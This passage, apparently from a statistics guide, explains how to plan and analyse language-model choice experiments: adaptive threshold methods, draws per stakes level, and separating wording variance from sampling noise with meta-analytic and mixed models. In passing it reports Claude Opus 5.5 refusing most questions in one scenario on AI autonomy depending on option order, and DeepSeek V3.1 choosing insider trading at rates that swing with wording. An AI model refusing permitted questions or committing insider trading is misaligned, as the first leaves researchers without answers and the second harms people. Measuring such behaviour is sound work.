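In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (2026), Chopin, Szinte and colleagues simulated six methods with 60, 90 and 120 trials. One used fixed levels, and the other five were adaptive: psi, psi-marginal, a simpler method called ZEST, and two versions of psi that adjust their grid of candidates during the experiment. When the simulated observer's curve only rose, every adaptive method had a median bias below 1%, while the fixed levels had one above 3.5%. With 120 trials, psi-marginal's estimates were 3.6 times as precise as those from fixed levels and 1.6 times as precise as those from psi.

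Part of the bias at fixed levels came from the analysis, which assumed a lapse rate of 1.75% when the true rate varied from 0.5% to 3.5%. The difference in precision depends on the ladder's width relative to the curve's. By the planning rule, the variance from an even ladder is about slope × range / 4 times the variance from putting every draw at the threshold, where the range counts one gap per level. For the graded set this ratio is 3, so even perfect placement could make the threshold estimate only about 1.7 times as precise. On a ladder much wider than the curve, an adaptive method can improve precision far more.

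Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers whose performance rises and then falls. This happens in tests of depth perception, where people can't see depth if the difference between the two eyes' images is too small or too large. Methods that assumed a steadily rising curve had median biases above 4,000%, and more trials hardly helped. When the methods allowed for a fall, every median bias was below 5%, and psi-marginal with 120 trials was about as precise as it was for rising curves.

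Allowing for a fall in the curve made it harder to recognise observers who answered at random. Fixed levels produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these observers, psi for more than a fifth, and psi-marginal for about 4% with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. Chopin and colleagues therefore recommend psi-marginal, or its version with an adjustable grid, whether or not the curve is likely to fall.

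Language models can also have curves that fall where they should rise. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues exclude a scenario if the share of answers choosing the sure payment drops by more than both 5 percentage points and 2.25 standard errors from one amount to the next higher one. Qwen3-8B failed this test in scenarios where tokens determined how strongly a model would be steered towards helpful behaviour, and several models failed it in the pension fund scenario.

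Checking whether the curve turns back requires repeated draws at each stakes level. When the share is near one half, 50 draws per level can detect a drop of about 23 percentage points, but ten draws can detect only a drop of more than 50 points. An adaptive search that soon concentrates on one crossing might never test the region where the curve turns back, so a researcher should first run a pilot over the whole ladder of stakes.

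Adaptive methods also slow down experiments on language models more than experiments on people. A person answers one question at a time anyway, but a researcher can send a model hundreds of prompts at once, and choosing each level after the previous answer gives up that speed. Running two or three batches and choosing new levels between them is usually a better compromise. The full adaptive methods make more sense when each draw is expensive, for example because the model has to complete a long task before it chooses. Their grid of candidate curves should then include very steep slopes, since a grid with only gradual curves would fit a step curve badly.

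### Sample sizes in published studies

Recent studies of language models differ widely in how they divide their draws among stakes levels. We can compare them using the planning rule if we assume that each study's model has a curve that rises from 25% to 75% over one tenth of the tested range. The last column shows the precision for a step curve, which is plus or minus half the gap between adjacent levels, measured from their midpoint.

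| Study | Levels × draws per level | Total draws | 95% interval for a gradual curve | Precision for a step curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, shutdown and other consequences | 11 × 50 | 550 | ±0.19 intensity points | ±0.5 intensity points |
| Cedro and colleagues, price of inconvenience | 100 × 5 | 500 | a factor of 1.19 each way | a factor of 1.05 each way |
| Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, token gambles | 11 × 50 | 550 | ±0.19 tokens | ±0.5 tokens |
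| Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, dollar gambles | 41 × 50 | 2,050 | ±0.9% of expected value | ±1.25% of expected value |

For a gradual curve, the first three designs are equally precise, with intervals that extend 1.9% of the tested range in either direction. Five draws at each of 100 levels work as well as 50 draws at each of 11 because the total number of draws is nearly the same. For a step curve, the design with 100 levels is about ten times as precise as the two with 11. Since most current frontier models have step curves, many levels with few draws at each would be the better default for measuring an indifference point. The dollar gambles have enough levels and enough draws per level, but they use almost four times as many draws in total.

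Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues treat half a gap as the limit of their resolution. They conclude that a scenario has shifted a model's indifference point only if the entire interval for the shift is more than half a gap from zero. This keeps them from reading too much into 50 identical answers.

Their stability scores are standard errors of the indifference point multiplied by the square root of the number of draws, so they need converting before they can be compared with the standard errors here. Claude Opus 5's score of 0.312 tokens is the standard error with one draw per amount. With 50 draws per amount, the standard error is 0.312 / √50, or 0.044 tokens.

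*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) varied the prompts instead of only repeating them. It measured how many times larger a delayed reward had to be before the model would wait, and at each ratio it combined answers about eight immediate amounts, from 30 to 800. If the model is more patient with large sums than with small ones, the combined curve will be flatter than any of the eight separate curves. A researcher who used its slope to plan the next study would then overestimate the number of draws needed for a single amount.

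The planning rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate the slope roughly from a published standard error. In Cedro and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for an hour's wait for an appointment was €11.09, with a bootstrap standard deviation of €0.70. That standard deviation is 0.027 on the log scale, which implies a slope of about 11 per tenfold increase in the reward. For an hour's wait for food, the price was €52.47 and the standard deviation €4.90, which implies a slope of about 5. Their ladder had steps of about 10%, fine enough to show that both curves were gradual. On a ladder with tenfold gaps and ten draws per level, a model with a slope of 11 and a threshold in the middle of a gap would look like a perfect step about nine times out of ten.

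## Separating wording variance from sampling variance

The planning rule gives sample sizes for one fixed prompt. A researcher who wants the average indifference point over all prompts with the same meaning also has to choose how many wordings to test. That choice depends on how much the true threshold varies between wordings. The spread of the fitted thresholds doesn't show that variation directly, because it also includes sampling noise.

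### A model with two variances

Suppose that each wording of the confidence dilemma has its own true threshold on the log10 scale. Over all wordings with the same meaning, these thresholds have a mean and a standard deviation, τ (tau). The square of τ is the wording variance. The fitted threshold for one wording is then

estimate = mean + wording effect + sampling error.

The sampling error has variance s² / n, where n is the number of draws per stakes level and s² is the variance with a single draw at each level. By the planning rule, s² is the spacing divided by the slope, which is 0.42 for the graded set. Averaging the estimates for J wordings gives

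Var(average) = τ² / J + s² / (J × n).

More draws reduce only the last term. More wordings reduce both.

Suppose τ is 0.3, so that about two-thirds of wordings have a threshold within a factor of two of the average. A researcher who tests one wording with 100 draws per level has a sampling variance of 0.0042 and reports an interval that extends by a factor of 1.3 each way. As an estimate for the average wording, the same result has a variance of 0.09 + 0.0042, and the interval should extend by a factor of 4.0. The researcher can't detect this extra uncertainty from the data, because estimating τ requires more than one wording.

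Using ten wordings with ten draws per level keeps the total at 500 draws but lowers the variance to 0.009 + 0.0042 = 0.0132 and the factor to 1.7. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the spread from ten numbers, so the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26 and the factor to 1.8.

The table shows other ways to divide 500 draws over the five-level ladder:

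| Wordings × draws per level | Wording part of variance | Sampling part | Factor each way if τ is known | Typical factor with a t quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.0900 | 0.0042 | 4.0 | no interval |
| 2 × 50 | 0.0450 | 0.0042 | 2.7 | 660 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.0180 | 0.0042 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

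The sampling part of the variance depends only on the total number of draws, so spreading the same draws over more wordings always makes the average more precise. But with five draws per level, about 40% of wordings with the graded set's curve would produce separated data, so their individual fits would have an infinite slope. Someone also has to write each wording and check that its meaning hasn't changed.

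If a new wording has a fixed cost, the best number of draws per level is

n = √( (s² / τ²) × (cost of a wording / cost of one draw at every level) ).

For example, if a new wording uses as much of the budget as 100 draws (20 at each of the five levels), the formula gives √(4.67 × 20), or about ten draws per level. For a model with a τ of only 0.1, it gives 29.

### Estimating τ by subtraction

The standard methods for estimating τ come from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question. A study there plays the part of a wording here. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, review 16 estimators. The simplest, by Hedges and Olkin, is a subtraction:

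estimated τ² = variance of the estimates − average sampling variance.

The five wordings described earlier had thresholds of about $320, $630, $1,000, $1,260 and $4,000, or 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.6 on the log scale. Their variance is 0.165 and their standard deviation 0.41. What this implies about τ depends on how many draws produced the five numbers:

| Draws per level | Average sampling variance | Estimated τ² | Estimated τ |
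|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.210 | −0.045 | 0 |

The raw standard deviation of the fitted thresholds overstates τ, the standard deviation of the true thresholds across wordings, because it also includes sampling error. With ten draws per level, the fitted thresholds would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 in log10 units, or a factor of 1.6, even if wording had no effect. If τ is 0.3, the raw standard deviation is about 0.36 with ten draws per level and 0.48 with three.

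A negative result, as in the last row, means that the estimates differ less than expected from sampling noise alone, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect. With five wordings and a true τ of 0.3, the result is negative in about 13% of experiments with ten draws per level and 34% with three. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) gives a medical example with three studies of a genetic variant. Three estimators all gave a τ of zero, but the 95% interval for τ reached 0.33. At that value, 90% of the variation would come from real differences between the studies.

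Researchers usually replace a negative estimate of τ² with zero. Veroniki and colleagues note that this makes the estimator too high on average, so an average of τ² over many dilemmas should include the negative values. If most dilemmas give negative values, the sampling variances are probably overestimated. Strong position bias can cause this when the researcher balances the option orders exactly.

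If the curves are steps and every wording switches somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, every estimate is the midpoint, $3,162, and the subtraction gives a τ of zero, although the true thresholds could differ by almost a factor of ten. If the wordings switch in several different gaps between levels, rounding each threshold to a midpoint adds roughly gap² / 12 to the variance. This is 0.083 for tenfold gaps, nearly as large as the wording variance in the example, and 0.003 for levels a factor of 1.5 apart.

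### Paule–Mandel and Hartung–Knapp

The subtraction treats all wordings alike, even if some estimates are much noisier than others. This happens when a threshold is near the end of the ladder or some answers are unusable. The Paule–Mandel estimator gives the noisier estimates less weight:

1. Try a value of τ², and give each wording the weight 1 / (its sampling variance + τ²).
2. Compute the weighted average of the estimates.
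3. Compute Q, the sum of weight × (estimate − average)².
4. If Q is above J − 1, try a larger τ². If it is below, try a smaller one. Stop when Q equals J − 1.

If Q is below J − 1 even when the wording variance is set to zero, the estimate is zero. When all the sampling variances are equal, this method gives the same result as the subtraction. Veroniki and colleagues recommend it over the DerSimonian–Laird method, which is the default in much software but can underestimate large differences between studies.

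Suppose four of the five wordings had ten draws per level and the $4,000 wording had only three. Subtraction would give a τ of 0.32. Paule–Mandel would give a lower value, 0.28, because the most extreme estimate is also the least reliable. That wording would have a weight of 4.6 and each of the others 8.3, so the weighted average would be 2.94, or about $870.

The Hartung–Knapp interval for the average is

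average ± t × √( q / sum of the weights ), with q = Q / (J − 1),

where t comes from Student's distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Paule–Mandel makes q equal to 1 whenever its estimate of τ² is positive. Here the interval is 2.94 ± 2.78 × 0.163, or about $310 to $2,500. With 1.96 in place of the t quantile, it would be a much too optimistic $420 to $1,800.

When all the estimates are equally precise, the Hartung–Knapp interval is the ordinary t interval for their mean. A researcher who uses the same ladder and number of draws for every wording can therefore compute a t interval from the J fitted thresholds and get a reasonable result without estimating τ.

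If the estimates happen to agree closely, q falls below 1 and can be arbitrarily small, which can make the interval too short. A modified version keeps q at 1 or above. Röver and colleagues compared the two in simulations of 2 to 11 studies, with 10,000 data sets per condition. The original interval worked very well when all studies were equally precise, but its coverage fell when the precisions differed, especially with few studies. The modified interval kept its coverage close to or above the nominal level, but was very wide with two or three studies. In the genetic example, q was 0.31, and only the modified interval included the possibility of no association. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes further alternatives for small samples, including exact intervals from Monte Carlo sampling.

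All these intervals are for the average threshold across wordings. The threshold for a single new wording can be much further from the estimate. With ten wordings, ten draws per level and a τ of 0.3, the 95% range for a new wording's true threshold extends by a factor of 5.3 above and below the estimate, compared with 1.8 for the average.

### How many wordings it takes to measure τ

The estimate of τ is itself very uncertain. If sampling noise is negligible, the chi-square distribution gives these 95% intervals, as multiples of the estimate:

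| Wordings | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

For the five wordings with 200 draws per level, the estimate of 0.40 has an interval of 0.24 to 1.17. A typical wording might therefore move the threshold by a factor of 1.7 to 15, and more draws wouldn't help narrow that range.

With fewer draws, sampling noise widens the interval further. The Q-profile method allows for this by accepting every τ² whose Q lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-square distribution. With ten draws per level, it gives 0.13 to 1.15 for the same five estimates. Van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, point out that the method is exact only under the model's assumptions, which real data usually violate. The assumptions here are that the true thresholds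 and the sampling errors are normally distributed and that the sampling variances are known.

Meta-analyses have the same difficulty estimating the variance between studies. In an example from *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance*, the Paule–Mandel estimate of that variance is 0.049, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.156. A study that compares how sensitive two models are to wording would need dozens of wordings, whereas ten may be enough to estimate the average threshold.

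### Fitting all the wordings together

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates everything from the individual answers in one step:

log-odds of "break" = (intercept + aⱼ) + (slope + bⱼ) × x.

The terms aⱼ and bⱼ shift the intercept and slope for wording j. The model treats them as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its variances instead of a separate curve for every wording. The threshold of a typical wording is −intercept / slope. If all wordings have the same slope, τ is the standard deviation of aⱼ divided by that slope, so a τ of 0.3 with a slope of 2.4 means that aⱼ has a standard deviation of 0.72 in log-odds.

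*Modeling psychophysical data at the population-level* (Moscatelli, Mezzetti and Lacquaniti, 2012) proposed this model for experiments with several participants, with two methods for computing a confidence interval for its threshold. The delta method uses the same formula as for a single curve, but the variances include differences between participants. The bootstrap draws a new group of participants from the fitted normal distribution, simulates their answers, and refits the model. According to the manual for their software, CRAN's *Package {MixedPsy}*, the delta method can give an incorrect variance, so the slower bootstrap is recommended.

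In one of their data sets, seven people judged how long a target moved. For downward motion, the mixed model estimated the threshold at 833 milliseconds, with a standard error of 17 and a bootstrap interval of 792 to 866. The traditional two-step analysis, which fits a curve to each person's judgments and then averages the thresholds, gave 825 milliseconds. The standard deviation between people was 45, which implies a standard error of 45 / √7, also 17, so the mixed model's estimate was no more precise.

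In simulations with eight people and 360 answers each, the 95% intervals from the mixed model and the two-step analysis each missed the true threshold in 49 of 1,000 experiments. The mixed model was better at detecting a difference in slope between two conditions. It detected one small difference in 79.5% of experiments, compared with 59.3% for the two-step analysis.

For an indifference point, the two-step approach is adequate if each wording has enough draws for its own fit. The mixed model is more useful with many wordings and only a few draws for each, because it can include wordings whose separate fits would fail. Moscatelli and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that each random effect needs more than five clusters, which here are wordings. The standard mixed model fixes the ends of the curve at 0 and 1, but *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025)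 describes a Bayesian hierarchical model that also estimates lapse rates.

### Resampling whole wordings

A bootstrap can include wording variance without assuming a normal distribution. For each replicate, the researcher draws J wordings with replacement from the J tested, keeps all the answers to each, and repeats the full analysis. The researcher doesn't need to resample the answers within each wording as well, because the fitted thresholds already contain sampling error and resampling the answers would count it twice.

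Resampling wordings gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few wordings. For the five thresholds from $320 to $4,000, the percentile interval for the average is about $500 to $2,200, while the t interval is $310 to $3,200. The percentile interval is narrower because resampling the same five thresholds produces less variation than drawing five new wordings would, and because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated spread. If thresholds are normally distributed, a nominal 95% percentile interval covers the true average about 85% of the time with five wordings, 90% with ten and 93% with 20. Veroniki and colleagues likewise report poor coverage when researchers resample whole studies to get an interval for τ. With fewer than about 20 wordings, the t interval is better.

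### Why pooling makes the curve look gradual

Fitting one logistic curve to the combined answers from all the wordings gives an interval that is too narrow and changes the apparent slope.

Suppose a model follows a step curve for each of ten wordings. It switches to "break" between $10 and $100 for one wording, between $100 and $1,000 for four, between $1,000 and $10,000 for four, and between $10,000 and $100,000 for one. The researcher asks each wording once at every level. The combined counts of "break" are 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, the same as in the graded set. The fitted curve has a threshold of $1,000 and a slope of 2.4, which looks like a gradual trade-off between secrecy and money, even though the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

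More draws don't reveal the problem. With ten draws for each wording and level, the pooled counts are 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 out of 100. The slope is still 2.4, but the interval for the threshold narrows to $750–$1,340 because it treats the 500 answers as independent. There are only ten switching points, one per wording. A t interval based on the midpoints of the ten gaps where the wordings switch runs from about $250 to $4,100.

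Pooling also flattens gradual curves, but less than steep ones. If each wording has a slope of 2.4 and τ is 0.3, the pooled slope is about 2.2. In *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) simulated a related case in which an observer's threshold drifted during the experiment. The combined curve was 3% to 26% wider than the observer's curve at any one moment.

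Economists face the same issue when they model a group of people. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents a community's choices as a weighted mixture of individual choice rules, because a single rule usually can't reproduce their variety. A mixture of logistic curves with different thresholds isn't logistic.

Pooling wordings with different thresholds flattens the fitted curve. A researcher can avoid this by giving each wording its own threshold in the fit, either as a separate parameter or through a mixed model. The counts for each wording are usually enough to tell whether a shallow curve comes from pooling or from a gradual change within each wording. Mixed answers to a single prompt suggest a gradual curve, provided the option order was the same each time.

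### The beta-binomial model

Schütt and colleagues proposed another way to handle extra variation. Data are overdispersed when the counts vary more than independent draws with a fixed probability would. Their model divides the answers into blocks and lets the probability of "break" vary randomly from block to block around the fitted curve. The share of "break" answers in a block of n draws then has the variance

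P × (1 − P) × [η² + (1 − η²) / n].

The variance for a block of n draws is 1 + (n − 1) × η² times the ordinary variance, where η (eta) runs from 0 to 1. When η is 0.2, this multiplier is 1.36 for blocks of ten draws and almost 5 for blocks of 100. The standard deviation of a block's share never falls below η × √(P × (1 − P)), however large the block. At the threshold, this minimum is 10 percentage points when η is 0.2.

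The model worked well in their simulations when overdispersion was moderate. With an η of 0.2, intervals for the threshold and the width of the curve covered the true value 92% to 97% of the time. With an η of 0.5, coverage for the threshold fell to around 80% in some designs, because their default prior favours small values of η. They considered 0.5 extreme, since none of 489 data sets from vision experiments had an estimated η above 0.35.

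Schütt and colleagues stress that the fitted model doesn't show what caused the overdispersion. For a language model, the cause could be wording, a change to the model during the experiment, or a logistic curve that doesn't fit. A mixed model can at least attribute variation to wordings, because each answer is labeled with its prompt.

The beta-binomial model also treats the blocks as independent. This assumption is wrong if each block is one wording at one stakes level, because a wording with a high threshold lowers the share of "break" answers at every level.

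No value of η can represent that shared shift. For ten wordings with ten draws per level and a τ of 0.3, the resulting interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. The correct factor is 1.7, and ignoring wording gives 1.3.

Combining all the wordings at a level into one block is worse. If every level uses the same ten wordings, their differences average out in the same way at each level, the combined shares follow a smooth curve, and the estimate of η is near zero. Schütt and colleagues advise more generally that researchers keep data from systematically different situations apart, for example when some natural images make a task harder or easier. They also say that estimating η takes about ten blocks or more, and a five-level ladder with one block per level has only five.

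### Whether wordings are a random sample

The t interval, the mixed model and the whole-wording bootstrap all treat the tested wordings as a random sample from a larger population. Psychologists have long argued about this assumption. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested a limited set of words on a group of people, allowed for differences between people but not between words, and then drew conclusions about language in general. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and recommended tests that treat both people and words as random. By the same reasoning, an interval that reflects only the variation in responses to each of ten prompts can't support a claim about a dilemma in general.

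Edward Wike and James Church replied in 1976 that psychologists rarely choose words at random, and that Clark's tests make real effects harder to detect. Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers were applying Clark's remedy too mechanically. They wrote that the ordinary test across people can already be correct when an experiment matches or counterbalances the words across conditions.

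The choice of target greatly affects the interval. If the target is the average over only the ten wordings tested, wording variance does not contribute, and the interval in the running example extends by a factor of 1.3. If the target is a population of wordings, the factor is 1.8.

Comparisons between conditions are less sensitive to the choice, because differences that affect both conditions equally cancel out. Moscatelli and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which five people judged durations with and without an invisible flicker. Each condition's threshold had a standard error of 7 milliseconds, so the difference would have a standard error of about 10 milliseconds if the conditions were independent. The paired analysis found a difference of 33 milliseconds with a t value of 8.83, which implies a standard error of less than 4 milliseconds. Testing two language models on the same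 wordings could make their comparison more precise in the same way, but only if the wordings shift both models' thresholds similarly.

Researchers can partly meet Wike and Church's objection by generating wordings with a defined procedure. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) translate a prompt through a series of very different languages and back into English. They then divide the variance of a model's responses into parts due to the user's intent, the phrasing, and the remaining randomness. Their wordings are drawn from the population of everything the translation procedure could produce. That population may not resemble what users write, and the method counts any change of meaning in translation as a wording effect.

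Mikaelson and colleagues chose their reference class by hand. It includes 37 rewrites of the prompt's structure and 31 versions with an added sentence, each aimed at a plausible source of instability. They compare variation between runs of one prompt to test–retest reliability in psychology, and variation between versions to parallel-forms reliability. For the versions, they report the largest difference between fitted indifference points and a trimmed range covering 80% of them. A range requires no assumption about a population of wordings, but it doesn't estimate τ, because it includes sampling noise and grows with the number of wordings. For normally distributed thresholds, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five wordings and about 4.3 with 37.

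There is little reason to treat a hand-written list of wordings as a random sample. Wordings by one author may be too similar, which makes τ too small, while wordings designed to provoke instability may make it too large. The most informative result for such a list is a table with the threshold and sampling interval for each wording. Suppose that in five prompts the model "promised" to keep the secret and the thresholds are near $5,000, while in five others it "agreed" to and the thresholds are near $200. The geometric mean is about $1,000, which is far from every threshold, and the table would show that the thresholds differ by verb.

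Separate results also show when a single case is unusual. In Moscatelli and colleagues' motion data, the evidence that people differed in slope came largely from one participant. Removing that person cut the varying-slope model's advantage from 61 points to 5 on the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity.

The highest and lowest estimates in such a table need some caution because they are usually partly due to chance. A mixed model corrects for this by pulling each wording's estimate towards the average. With ten draws per level and an estimated τ of 0.35, each of the five estimates keeps about 75% of its distance from the average on the log scale, so the $4,000 threshold becomes about $2,800 and the $320 threshold about $420.

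## How far wording moves measured indifference points

The examples so far used invented wording effects, but Mikaelson and colleagues measured real ones for four current frontier models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Rewording a simple gamble moved Claude Opus 5's indifference point by almost a tenth of the gamble's average payoff but hardly moved the other three models' indifference points. Evidence from other tasks suggests that the steadiness of those three depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

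### One gamble in many wordings

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the base prompt of their token gamble, which offers a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. Their 37 structural variants rewrite the prompt without, in their view, changing its information. Some give the probabilities as decimals or as "5 in 10 times", some put the options in a table, and others write the instructions in the style of a contract, a game show or a detective novel. The 31 semantic variants add details that shouldn't sway a model with a settled preference, for example that a financial advisor will review the answer or that it is a Tuesday.

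Only the structural variants measure wording variance in the strict sense, because the other variants add new information, such as "Most people choose the certain amount." Even some of the structural variants add to the base prompt that the model's goal is to maximize its tokens.

These are the results in tokens. The last three rows come from changing the option order, whether the model saw the eleven sure amounts together or separately, and the answer format.

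| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws (standard deviation) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants (range of 80%) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic variants (range of 80%) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

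Mikaelson and colleagues call Claude Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the other models. This must be a slip, because lower values mean more stable behaviour on all of these measures and Opus 5 has the highest value in every row.

If the indifference points are roughly normally distributed, the middle 80% of them span about 2.5 standard deviations, so the observed range of 0.860 tokens implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 tokens between wordings. That is nearly eight times the standard error from sampling, which was 0.044 tokens with the 50 draws that each fit used. Dividing 0.860 by 0.312 would give a misleading ratio of about three, because 0.860 is a range over many wordings and 0.312 is a standard deviation scaled to one draw per amount.

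For Opus 5, 550 draws with one wording give the indifference point for that wording to within about 0.09 tokens, but the average over similar wordings only to within about 0.7 tokens. Dividing the same 550 draws among ten wordings, with five draws per amount for each wording, would reduce the margin for the average to about 0.3 tokens.

The other models' indifference points may have shifted slightly despite the zeros in the table. These models appear to follow step curves, and if they do, a rewording that moved the switch from 9.1 to 9.9 tokens would register as no change. Opus 5's range over the structural variants is less than the gap between adjacent sure amounts, so the table can't rule out that the other models move almost as much. They probably don't, since a model that follows expected value would switch at the same amount under every wording. Testing sure amounts a tenth of a token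 apart would show whether they do.

### Scenarios that leave the rule open

Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded realistic scenarios in which models tended to avoid risk. In three of them, the bad outcome was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and nothing in the prompt indicated whether the model should maximize that quantity or show restraint. Rewording these scenarios shifted the indifference point by 0.15 to 0.24 of the ladder's length, which would be 1.5 to 2.4 tokens on the token ladder. In three matched scenarios, the same bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06 of the ladder's length, which would be 0.1 to 0.6 tokens.

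The models departed from expected value about equally in both kinds of scenario, so calculating expected values can't be the only source of stability. The researchers tentatively suggest that wording matters less when a scenario lets a model follow a single rule, whatever that rule is. Without one, the model decides afresh in each answer, and small changes to the text can change its decision.

Three scenarios of each kind are not much evidence. The larger shifts may also overstate the effect of wording. In some scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the shift came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt, and a model that becomes less cautious after reading that sentence is responding to an instruction.

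Small changes can also determine whether there is an indifference point to measure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of these questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts. If a researcher dropped the refusals in that scenario, the estimate of Opus 5.5's indifference point would come almost entirely from prompts that listed the sure option first.

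### Prices and moral choices

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) provides evidence closer to an exchange rate between a good and money. It measured how strongly sellers' persuasive cues influence AI shoppers and expressed each cue's influence as a percentage of the price. GPT-4o's results under four equivalent phrasings of the instructions were:

| Cue | Lowest price equivalent | Highest price equivalent | Highest / lowest |
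|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof, weak | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5 |
| Social proof, moderate | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.3 |
| Social proof, strong | 10.2% | 17.7% | 1.7 |
| Social proof, very strong | 16.4% | 24.7% | 1.5 |
| Gain/loss framing | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1.4 |
| Neutral sentence | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.3 |

The four strengths of social proof kept their order under every phrasing, but strong social proof and gain/loss framing swapped ranks under one phrasing. For the three most influential cues, the standard deviation between phrasings, including sampling noise, was 0.06 to 0.12 on the log10 scale, well below the 0.3 assumed for the confidence dilemma. These estimates are rough because they come from only four phrasings. For strong social proof, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.07 to 0.43.

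Buchanan and Foster found a larger effect for Ministral 3, whose estimated risk aversion differed by a factor of 2.7 between wordings. Neither result makes 0.3 an unreasonable planning value, but both suggest that wording effects differ a lot between models and questions.

Wording can move choice rates in moral dilemmas much further. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) took a published scenario about insider trading and changed details such as the company's name, the tool names and the wording of the messages, while keeping the decision the same. With 300 draws per version, DeepSeek V3.1's rate of violations varied by 49.5 percentage points between versions that differed only in wording. The standard error is at most about 3 points per version, so sampling error explains little of this variation.

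That experiment has no ladder, but the slope of a choice curve can be used to convert a change in choice rates into a shift in the threshold. Moving a probability from 25% to 75% changes the log-odds by 2.2. On a curve as steep as the graded set's, that equals a threshold shift of 2.2 / 2.4, or 0.92 on the log scale, which is a factor of about eight. On a steeper curve, the same change in choice rates would correspond to a smaller shift.

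The changes had little effect on some other models in the study. These models may reliably refuse insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognise this particular scenario and refuse. The second possibility is a good reason to write new dilemmas when testing the effect of wording.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable effect of rewording in four models. The dilemmas were about whether to protect a living being or an object first. Another model rewrote each prompt once, and 262 pairs remained after two AI judges checked that the meaning was unchanged. This is good evidence that the rewrites didn't shift the overall rate of protecting the living being. It is weaker evidence about wording variance, which measures shifts in individual dilemmas, because some dilemmas could have shifted up and others down by the same amount.

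*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models' positions on 16 moral dilemmas stayed in nearly the same order after rewording, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. These correlations don't measure how far the indifference points moved, because a rewording that shifted every position by the same amount would leave the order unchanged.

### What variance decompositions add

A variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of results among its sources, such as wording, repeated sampling and the choice of model. Four recent studies of language models reach very different conclusions about how much wording matters, partly because they measured different things.

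Three judge models rated the safety of 141 responses, and Messing decomposed the variance of the average rating. Differences between judges contributed 43.8%, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%, and wordings that affected some judges differently from others contributed 12.4%. Someone who studies only one model would see the last two as wording variance, so the 0.5% figure is too low for such a study. The result also suggests that testing two models on identical wordings may not cancel much of the wording effect, since little of it was common to all the judges.

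On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy to prompt-related terms. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. One prompt that produces unreadable answers could likewise inflate the estimated wording variance of an indifference point, so researchers should fix or exclude such a prompt before the analysis.

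The effect of wording also depends on how much the prompts differ. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. Those prompts used different strategies for getting creative answers, so 36% would be a poor estimate of the effect of paraphrasing.

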